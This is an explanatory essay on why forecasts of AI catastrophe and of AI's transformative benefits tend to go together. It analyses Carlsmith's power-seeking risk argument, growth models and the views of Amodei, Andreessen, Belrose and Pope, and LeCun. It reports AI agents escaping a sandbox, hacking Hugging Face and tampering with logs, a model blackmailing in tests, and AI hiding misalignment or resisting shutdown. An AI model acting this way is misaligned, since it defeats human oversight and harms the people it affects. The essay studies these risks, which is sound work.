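# Why belief in AI catastrophe and belief in AI's transformative power come together

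## Two forecasts about the same technology

Belief in AI catastrophe is the view that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Belief in AI's transformative power is the view that the same technology could cure most diseases, speed up science and greatly raise economic growth. The same researcher or company head often holds both views, although one sounds pessimistic and the other optimistic. In 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* remarked that the opposing sides of the public argument about AI agree that it is enormously powerful but disagree about whether it will save or destroy us. The British magazine Prospect similarly reported that year that both "doomers", who fear that AI will eliminate humanity, and "accelerationists", who want AI research to go faster, think the actions they propose could affect countless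 human lives.

People who believe one forecast often believe the other largely because both assume that somebody will build AI powerful enough to transform the world. This assumption, called the capability premise, often includes a predicted date. A person who expects AI to remain a handy office tool has little reason to expect it either to cure diseases or to cause human extinction.

### The terms

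Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but the term is loose. The host of the World Economic Forum's podcast *Radio Davos* explained it as AI "smarter than humans at just about everything", which is a stricter standard, since a system could do most office jobs adequately without being smarter than the people who now hold them. AI Impacts, a research group, uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its surveys of AI researchers. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a machine that did an accountant's work perfectly but cost ten times the accountant's salary would not qualify.

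A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI or HLMI will arrive, usually given as the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of arriving. Someone with a timeline of 2035 therefore thinks there is also a 50% chance that it arrives later or never.

Catastrophe means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing such a catastrophe, though people who quote numbers in public do not always use this definition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defines p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, destroys humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) uses a wider definition and warns that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

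Forecasts also differ in their deadlines. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same article gives the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, as 10% to 20%, with no deadline. One person could hold both estimates without contradiction, so they don't show that Hinton is the more worried of the two. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", a remark Axios printed beside his estimate.

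AI can cause a catastrophe through misalignment or misuse. A misaligned system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. In misuse, the system does what a person asks, but the person asks for something terrible.

### Both forecasts in one person

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a convenient case because he has published both forecasts at length, several times. He set out the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He assumed, without arguing the point, that "powerful AI" (the term he prefers to AGI) would arrive reasonably soon, and asked what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards.

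Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and it can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

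From there he reasoned about what so much intelligence could and could not achieve. He estimated that in biology perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, accounts for more than half of all progress. Small numbers of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years after the discovery first became possible. He inferred that a shortage of skilled minds limits progress and that many more of them could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. He still expected delays, because cells grow at their own speed, some data do not exist yet, and clinical trials take time and paperwork. He applied the same kind of reasoning to mental health, poverty, government and work, and conceded that all of it was guesswork that could easily be wrong.

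Amodei published a companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. He repeated the earlier essay's definition of powerful AI and asked the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million such geniuses appears around 2027. The country might have hostile aims. Terrorists might hire its citizens, or a dictator might own it. Even a peaceful one could put much of the world out of work or change everything too fast for societies to cope. Amodei said that the earlier essay dealt with the positive implications of the premise and that this one dealt with its disquieting implications.

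He was also careful not to overstate what follows from the premise. AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, he wrote, and even if it does, some or all of the dangers may not appear. He calls misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability, but he does not think theory alone shows that it is inevitable, or even probable.

Fortune (2023) quoted Amodei's guess that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. Axios reported that by 2024 his range was 10% to 25%, and that he expected things to go "really, really great" if AI did not destroy humanity. Asked for his p(doom) at an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025).

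Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's quoted answer is vaguer and could cover disasters that people survive. His figures of 25% and 75% add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future in which AI is moderately useful and little changes. He may have been speaking off the cuff and rounded that possibility down to zero, but the natural reading is that he was assuming AI would be transformative and giving odds only for what comes after.

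In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Amodei makes both forecasts. He begins with the benefits, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He mentions his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and his own early-stage cancer. Then he turns to loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and writes that "because it is such a powerful technology, these risks are serious". He concludes that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up.

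Between the two essays, he came to believe that AI was advancing much faster, and he brought forward the dates for both his hopes and his fears. In 2024 he counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, but by September 2026 he counted them from the present. He also now feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

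In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) describes AI as capable of "great good *and* great ill" and objects to picturing AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance depends on what developers and governments do, and that it could become very small with the right choices. This is compatible with his having given a number in 2025, because a forecast can allow for the choices that people will probably make, including the bad ones.

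Other heads of technology companies say similar things, if less carefully. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20% and said of AI that "most likely it'll be good", according to Axios. Sundar Pichai of Google called himself an optimist about p(doom) but conceded that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high". Axios explained that he is optimistic because he thinks humanity becomes more likely to rally as the danger grows. All of these people sell AI, and critics regard their warnings as advertising as much as their promises. A handful of executives can show only that the combination of beliefs exists, and surveys are needed to measure how common it is among everyone else.

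### The extinction statement of 2023

The best-known joint expression of the fear is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei signed it. So did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described as the two most cited computer scientists. The Center noted that the leaders of Meta had not signed.

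The Center kept the text short so that people who found it hard to voice such worries would have something they could sign. The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who thought extinction 1% likely could sign it alongside someone who thought it 90% likely. It doesn't mention benefits either, but the company heads' belief in AI's power is easy to infer from their jobs. Amodei had raised $7.3 billion for Anthropic by the time of the 2024 Axios column, which also described Altman as believing that AI will probably be great.

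The signatories were looking ahead at a time when AI systems were weak. Amodei recalls that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. By June 2026, he writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September he reported that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI now helps to build its successors. He also described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. These are a chief executive's descriptions, not independent measurements, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarized it, judged that current systems cannot yet cause humanity to lose control. Still, anyone who rejects the capability premise today has to judge it against these systems rather than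 the chatbots of 2023.

### Three claims that people run together

"Belief in doom and belief in AI's power come together" can mean at least three things. The logical claim is that the two forecasts share premises. The statistical claim is that people who hold one belief tend to hold the other. The persuasive claim is that convincing someone of the danger also convinces them of the power. These claims are easy to confuse. For example, a critic might notice that Amodei holds both beliefs and conclude that frightening the public makes it think more highly of Anthropic's products. That critic has moved from an observation about one man's opinions to a claim about how his words affect other people.

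An example without AI shows that one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a company plans a dam above a town. Some residents forecast that it will soon bring cheap electricity, and some forecast that it will one day burst and flood the town. Both forecasts require the dam to exist, so the logical claim is true. But suppose everyone in the town is already certain that the company will build it. Opinions about the flood then depend on the quality of the concrete, and opinions about cheap power depend on what the company will charge. Half of the people who fear a flood expect low bills, and so do half of the people who don't fear one, so the statistical claim is false. If somebody hands out leaflets about cracks in the concrete, fear of a flood goes up but nobody changes their mind about the bills, so the persuasive claim is false too.

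The threat could instead come from an old earth bank further up the valley, which may give way whether or not the company builds anything. The forecasts of a flood and of cheap power would then no longer share a premise. The same families might still believe both because they subscribe to the newsletter of an engineer who does. But a leaflet about the old bank would not raise their neighbours' hopes of cheap power, so only the statistical claim, that the two beliefs tend to occur together, would be true in this town.

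We can isolate the persuasive claim by keeping the old bank and removing the newsletter, so that fear of the flood and hope of cheap power are unrelated across the town. An engineer from the dam company then warns all the residents about the bank. They go home more afraid of a flood and also impressed by the company's engineers, so they expect more from its dam. If fear rises equally in every resident, and so does hope, the warning spreads both beliefs without creating a correlation between them, because the most fearful residents are still no more hopeful than anybody else.

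With AI, it is less likely that one of these claims holds while the others clearly fail. People disagree about whether anyone will build transformative AI, and disagreement about a shared premise is a reason to expect their two forecasts to rise and fall together. Each claim still needs its own kind of evidence. Anyone can check the logical claim by comparing the parts of the two arguments. Testing the statistical claim requires asking the same people both questions. Testing the persuasive claim requires an experiment in which only some people hear the warning and researchers then ask both groups how powerful they expect AI to become.

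## The premises that the two arguments share

Checking the logical claim requires a list of each argument's premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) provides one for catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, hoped that a numbered argument would make disagreement more productive. He considered only one danger, AI systems that seek power over people because something is wrong with their goals. He limited the argument to the period up to 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

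### Carlsmith's six premises

The list concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. A planning system uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to predict, for example, what would happen if the system tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans, but it isn't an APS system because its model covers only the game.

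Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming all the premises above it were true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
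| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He uses "incentives" in a wide sense. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material for making them, then carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables even though no customer wants a table to be flammable. Similarly, companies may build AI that plans and is strategically aware because that is the cheapest way to get something else they want.

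Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of control looks low compared with the rest of his argument. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, because developers select for good behaviour on tests and do not directly choose or understand the objectives that produce it. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought this might not be so hard to achieve. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many of the bad systems unless they were deceiving their testers.

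The damage premise requires harm costing roughly six times as much as Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought smaller accidents would come first and that companies and governments would respond to some of them with recalls, new laws or even bans. Disempowerment would happen only if all of those responses failed. The final 5% of doubt covers the possibility that AI systems in charge of the world would bring about a good outcome.

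In a note added in May 2022, he raised the total to more than 10% but did not change the six printed credences. He never claimed much precision. Putting low and high guesses into the same chain gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Some readers thought the method itself pushed the number down. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a 5% estimate means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was a lot of confidence. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the list of premises treats catastrophe as something to avoid, when the real task is to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. The review likens this to an objection from the researcher Nate Soares. If a disaster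 requires several conditions to hold together, each added condition lowers its estimated probability, but if many different failures could each cause a disaster, each one raises the total.

Carlsmith conceded that his figure was a lower bound, since AI could seize power even if some of the six premises were false, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also tried a version with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

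People who don't share Carlsmith's probability estimates have also found his list of premises useful. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to his premises in a table and uses the same definition of advanced capability.

### The case for enormous benefit

The optimistic case fits the same form. Amodei supplies most of the parts in *Machines of Loving Grace*, although he doesn't number them or attach probabilities:

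1. Very capable AI becomes feasible.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. It speeds up research and economic growth.
4. It does what people want.
5. The gains spread beyond those who own it.

He took feasibility for granted. On incentives, he wrote that the development of AI, and many of its benefits, seem inevitable because powerful market forces drive them, "unless the risks derail everything". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, compare the incentives to those for acquiring nuclear weapons, because AI promises military advantage as well as money. They also consider a precedent for holding back such a valuable technology: England's bans on skilled workers emigrating and manufacturers exporting machines. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people often smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually repealed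 the bans as futile.

Amodei guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He was very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, give a more exact argument for the effect on growth. They define explosive growth as an increase in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries. A modern economy can invest in more machines and research, but it can't quickly produce more workers. If AI can do people's work, the economy can also use its output to add AI workers, which then produce more output.

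In their simplest model, output is Y = AK^β. A is the level of technology, and K is the stock of machines, which now includes the computers that run AI workers. The exponent β measures how much output rises when the stock of machines grows. Research raises A, but good ideas get harder to find, and the ratio λ/φ measures how much technology a given increase in research effort eventually buys. Growth keeps accelerating if

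λ/φ + β > 1.

An estimate for the American economy puts λ/φ at about 0.32, so β only needs to exceed 0.68. If a second identical factory with identical AI workers produces as much as the first, β is 1 and the condition holds comfortably. The condition could still fail if land, energy or another input that can't be increased quickly mattered enough.

They then dropped the assumption that technology improves and asked whether cheap AI workers would be enough on their own to produce explosive growth. Using a middling estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and hardware prices of the time, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation, which they also considered possible, explosive growth looked unlikely until hardware became cheaper.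 They didn't strongly endorse the calculation, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Amodei assumes that AI will do what people want, but neither his essay nor the growth model shows that it will. He observes that an AI with the right goals would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an AI that lacks them, "we're back to talking about risks".

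Amodei is more confident that AI will produce gains than that those gains will spread. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Intelligence can't fix corruption and weak institutions as readily as it might solve problems in biology. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He calls 20% annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario" and says it won't happen by default.

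### Where the arguments agree and where they part

| Subject | Case for catastrophe | Case for benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Developers can build APS systems | Developers can build very capable AI |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build them | People have strong reasons to build and use it |
| Power | AI beats the best humans at research, strategy and similar tasks | AI speeds up research and growth |
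| Control | Developers deploy AI whose goals lead it to seek power | AI does what people want |
| Correction | People fail to stop it in time | People repair failures before they become permanent |
| Final result | Humanity loses control for good | The gains spread |

The arguments share their premises about feasibility and incentives. They nearly share the one about power, since Carlsmith gives scientific research as an example in his definition of advanced capability. They differ on control and correction. Amodei's essay has no separate premise about correction, but the case for benefit depends on one, because early systems will make mistakes and people have to survive them.

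*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) derives both the benefits and the dangers from a single premise, that AI takes over most AI research and development. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper concludes that if this happens, medical cures could arrive years or decades sooner. Cyberattacks and biological attacks could also come sooner, people could lose control over AI, and one government or company could overpower the others.

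Automating the research would not guarantee such an acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs become its inputs, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI progress without more people or chips. Feedback loops are common. For example, engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but they have still needed more engineers.

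Chan and colleagues express the difference with a number, r, which compares the growth of the AI workforce with the growing difficulty of research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each generation of AI adds more research effort than the next round of discoveries uses up, and it fades if r is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and there were no other constraints, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But other constraints may well slow it. A single training run can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration.

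Faster progress strengthens the case for benefit, but it also makes the correction premise of the case for catastrophe more likely to be true. Carlsmith warned that if AI improves very rapidly, people get less experience with small failures before they face large ones. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. An optimist who comes to expect AI to transform medicine faster should therefore also ask whether the safeguards can keep up.

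Bad control can also reduce the benefits of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu reason that if companies can't get AI to do what customers want, they will either not deploy it widely or keep people in charge of important decisions, and those people will slow everything else down. In their model, if people still have to do 10% of tasks, AI labour on the rest is practically unlimited, and plentiful automated work makes up only partly for the scarce human work, output rises a hundredfold. If misalignment instead leaves 25% of tasks to people and the tasks are much poorer substitutes for one another, output rises eightfold, which would average less than 30% a year if it took more than about eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider these figures unfavourable and think it unlikely that alignment problems will block explosive growth, but they don't rule it out.

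An AI that misbehaves openly in the laboratory may therefore never be released, so it would cause neither the hoped-for benefits nor a catastrophe. Carlsmith worries about systems that look good enough to deploy. A misaligned AI with long-term goals might behave well for years because open defiance wasn't yet worth the risk of detection. Meanwhile it could earn money and help discover drugs, so early benefits would not show that the control premise of the optimistic case was true.

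### Intelligence and goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 formulation, which Carlsmith quotes. If the thesis is true, nobody can count on a system clever enough to take over the world also being wise enough not to want to.

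Carlsmith illustrates the idea with suicide chess, a variant in which players try to lose. If a programmer builds a sophisticated AI to lose at chess and then makes it more intelligent, the AI gets better at losing. It does not conclude that it should be trying to win, or reducing poverty instead, even once it has learned what people mean by "good" and "right".

The thesis allows both arguments to assume the same capability. If it is true, a country of geniuses in a datacenter could work on malaria or on seizing power, and you couldn't tell which from their intelligence alone. Anyone who rejects the thesis because they think intelligence brings benevolence can accept everything Amodei says about AI's power without worrying about takeover.

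However, the thesis concerns only what is possible in principle, so it doesn't show that AI will have bad goals. Carlsmith notes, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, that intelligence and particular goals might still be strongly correlated in practice. Developers might reliably train good goals into intelligent systems, or they might reliably fail to do so.

To get from "any goal is possible" to "takeover is likely", Carlsmith also needs the claim that power helps with a wide variety of goals. An AI whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to beat the stock market would both do better with more money and computers, and neither could finish its work if somebody turned it off. If that claim is right, developers who get the goal slightly wrong may still get a system with a reason to resist them. The optimist has to reply that developers can give AI goals, or limits on how it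 pursues them, that remove this reason or make it too weak to matter.

### What a high p(doom) implies

AI systems can take control from humanity only if they are powerful enough. One common definition of transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Carlsmith says that AI progress that disempowered everyone would meet this definition. Anyone who forecasts an AI takeover is therefore also forecasting transformative AI.

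Call the probability that a person gives to the capability premise C, and call the probability of a takeover if that premise is true q. Then

p(takeover) = C × q.

Since q can't be more than 100%, the probability of takeover can't be more than C. A person who thinks there is a 60% chance of an AI takeover by 2070 must think there is at least a 60% chance of AI that powerful by 2070. The two forecasts have to use the same deadline, because a person can consistently give takeover a 60% chance by 2100 and powerful AI a 40% chance by 2050.

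A high p(doom) requires a high C, but a low p(doom) is compatible with almost any C. Someone who puts takeover at 1% may think that powerful AI is certain and almost certainly controllable, so that C is 100% and q is 1%. Or they may think that powerful AI has a 1% chance of existing and would certainly take over if it did.

Carlsmith's definitions follow the same pattern. He says he hasn't yet heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, so he chose one that leans towards being necessary. An AI probably can't take over without passing this threshold, but it might pass it and still be harmless.

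Two people can give the same p(doom) for different reasons, as Carlsmith's estimates illustrate. He puts the probability of feasibility and incentives together at 52%, and that of the other four premises, given those two, at just under 10%. A reader who keeps his figures for those four but is certain about feasibility and incentives gets a total of nearly 10%, about twice Carlsmith's, without being any more pessimistic about control. Another reader could also reach 10% by keeping the 52% and thinking a takeover almost twice as likely as Carlsmith does once people have the means and the motive to build APS systems.

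This logical connection barely constrains the views of people with moderate estimates. Someone who puts takeover at 10% must put C at only 10% or more, and so can still think that AI will probably never amount to much. Amodei is far more confident that powerful AI is coming than his own risk estimates require. The rule also covers only takeover, because weaker AI might cause a catastrophe by other means, such as by helping someone start a pandemic.

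A high p(doom) also does not imply that AI will do much good. A takeover requires great capability, but not 30% growth or a cure for cancer, and it could happen before anyone had used the AI for medicine. Someone who puts the probability of permanent loss of control at 90% can give at most 10% to a future in which humanity keeps control and enjoys the benefits permanently. They may still believe that AI could do everything Amodei describes if people managed to control it.

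### Tools and agents

The capability that cures diseases may not be the one that makes a takeover possible, though the argument so far has treated "very capable AI" as one thing. The systems Carlsmith describes must be able to plan and understand their strategic position, as well as be good at their work. If AI can do the medical research without being an agent (a system that pursues objectives of its own accord), then a person could have a high C for the benefits and a low C for takeover.

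Some evidence supports this. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, and Amodei himself describes it as a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Carlsmith observes that translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, and that specialised systems may often work better than general ones. He also distrusts arguments that AI must do a task the way people do, because he thinks such arguments have a poor record. For example, writing complex code and playing the video game StarCraft once seemed to require high-level planning, but when he wrote, it was unclear whether the AI systems that did these things planned at all.

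In 2025, Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that would explain what it observes and answer questions, with probabilities attached, but would not act in the world to achieve goals. Human scientists could use it to develop treatments, and developers could use it to check whether another AI's proposed action was dangerous. If it worked as intended, it would provide much of the research benefit without creating a system that seeks power.

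Amodei's forecast depends on a more independent system, a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or by instructing people, and invents new methods. He says the most common misconception about his views is that he expects AI to speed up biology just by analysing data. A system that only answered questions would leave the virtual biologist's work to humans, who are slower. Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. If people deliberately limit AI's independence out of fear, human decision-making could become the bottleneck that prevents explosive growth.

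This is also why Carlsmith put the probability of strong incentives to build AI agents at 80%. Much of the work people pay for, such as running a company or a scientific experiment, consists of making plans and carrying them out. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who points out that people want to reach their destination without driving, not to get good advice about the route. Carlsmith would be substantially reassured to learn that agents weren't especially useful, but he didn't expect to.

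Developers might also build an agent without intending to. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job with several modest systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into jobs. Together the systems run the company, although none of them has that as its goal. People could do some of the jobs as a safeguard, but competitors would be tempted to use something faster instead.

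The same worry applies to a system that only answers questions. Planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow may help it answer hard questions well, so training it to give better answers could produce a planner. Scientist AI would have to avoid becoming one, and it isn't obvious how a developer would confirm that it had. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a similar point about capabilities in general. An AI that writes better code might also write code to copy itself, and one that understands what people want might learn to manipulate them.

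Systems built since 2021 support Carlsmith's expectation. In 2021, he thought existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 research staff at leading AI companies were delegating core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegated all their coding. They cite Anthropic's own figure that AI did 26% of the company's research and development in August with only high-level human supervision.

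They also describe the OpenAI incident that worried Amodei. About 1,200 agents were supposed to take tests of their hacking ability separately, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. These agents were far from taking over the world, but they were not tools that wait for a question. Scientists could still cure many diseases with non-agentic AI, but some company would have to pay to develop it while its competitors were selling agents.

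## People who hold one belief without the other

Some people expect enormous benefits from AI but no catastrophe because they accept the premises that the two arguments share and reject one that only the argument for catastrophe needs. Marc Andreessen, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope do this, and Yann LeCun does so in part. Others reject the capability premise and so accept neither forecast. A few researchers think AI could ruin humanity without being generally intelligent, so they could fear catastrophe even if they expected few of the promised benefits.

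### Andreessen: machines have no goals

Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in technology companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argues that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from income to longevity, and that AI will give everyone more of it. He predicts that every child will have an AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He also expects economic growth to accelerate dramatically and people to be able to attempt anything from curing all diseases to travelling between the stars. He considers AI at least as important as electricity.

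He rejects the premise that AI could have goals that lead it to seek power. He says animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, but AI is code that people build, own and control. He concludes that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than your toaster will. He also complains that people who predict disaster offer no testable hypothesis and can't say how anyone would know the danger was getting close.

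The point about evolution is fair, since nobody should assume that software has an animal's instincts. But Carlsmith's argument depends on AI planning, not on its having instincts, and a chess program can plan to defend its queen without being alive. A toaster can't plan, so it is a poor comparison. The essayist Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, points out that it first describes AI as infinitely patient and compassionate and later insists that AI is only code. If code can be patient in the sense that makes it a good tutor, it could presumably be ruthless in the same sense.

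Some of Andreessen's critics share his hopes. *Why AI may not save the world*, a reply by a self-described "massively bullish" private equity investor, suggests that AI could let people live almost indefinitely. But the investor finds Andreessen's toaster argument too simple.

Andreessen's demand for a test can be answered better now than in 2023. Developers can check whether AI systems deceive their testers, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Such checks and incidents provide evidence about whether software can pursue ends its owners never chose, though not about whether a takeover would succeed.

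By 2026, Andreessen was if anything more impressed by AI's power. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (2026), he argued that AI is more than another hype cycle, citing agents and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI). Talking to Joe Rogan in May 2026, he still expected the long-term effects to be overwhelmingly positive and said AI augments people's thinking more than it replaces them. He has also blamed the pessimists for some of AI's bad behaviour, arguing that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, resorted to blackmail in tests because its training data included their stories about evil AI. If he is right about the cause, an AI system doesn't need to be alive to act against people, because it can learn to do so from its training data.

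### Belrose and Pope: control is easy

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Belrose and Pope argue that developers can choose an AI system's goals fairly reliably. They put the risk of extinction at 1% and call it "a tail risk worth considering", according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is much more pessimistic.

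Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't edit a child's brain, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. A developer can inspect and change every number in a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, and training adjusts those numbers to favour whatever behaviour the developer rewards. The developer can also run the same system through thousands of simulated situations and start again if it misbehaves. Human writing is full of ordinary moral judgements, so they expect a language model to learn them early, before it can carry out a dangerous plan.

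Nate Soares argues in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that being able to read the numbers isn't the same as understanding them, and that developers can't retrain a system after a mistake that has killed them. Byrnes objects that the reassuring comparison may not apply if future AI learns differently from current language models. He adds that even if an easy method of control exists, somebody may not bother to use it.

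The dispute is largely about whether methods that work on today's systems will keep working as AI becomes more capable. Developers might use each generation of trustworthy AI to help them control the next. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of Byrnes's reply considers this a reasonable hope but thinks it can't justify a risk estimate below 1% without a concrete proposal. The arithmetic supports the commenter, because if developers have to repeat this process ten times, and each repetition has an independent 1% chance of failing fatally, the total risk is nearly 10%.

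The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence for each side. OpenAI had complete access to its models' internals and still didn't prevent it. But people survived the failure and could learn from it, which is how Belrose and Pope expect control to improve.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, also believes in AI's power but rejects doom. In his essay *2023*, subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer", Ball (2026) recalls realising in 2023 that real artificial intelligence might be on the horizon. He writes that the US government's recent actions against the AI industry have confirmed many of his fears from that time.

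### LeCun: the wrong technology, and a controllable one

LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but he doesn't share their worries. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He has two separate reasons, which concern different premises.

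Yann LeCun thinks that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, cannot lead to human-like intelligence. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. According to Alliancy's account of his September 2026 lecture in Paris, a language model mostly learns to predict the next words in a text, while LeCun's design, called JEPA, builds an internal representation of its surroundings and tries to anticipate how they will change. For example, a language model can complete the sentence "the glass fell and...", whereas a world model should work out where the pieces will land.

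His other reason is that intelligent machines won't necessarily want power. He thinks the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers will build guardrails into AI, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, an article on the French site Developpez. He told Forlini that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did "exactly what they've been asked to do", but that OpenAI's sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He considers such incidents totally preventable.

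If LeCun succeeds in building human-level AI with world models, the capability premise will be true, and his low estimate of the danger will depend entirely on the guardrails. His doubts about language models are therefore a reason to expect human-level AI later, but not a reason to think the risk will be low once it exists.

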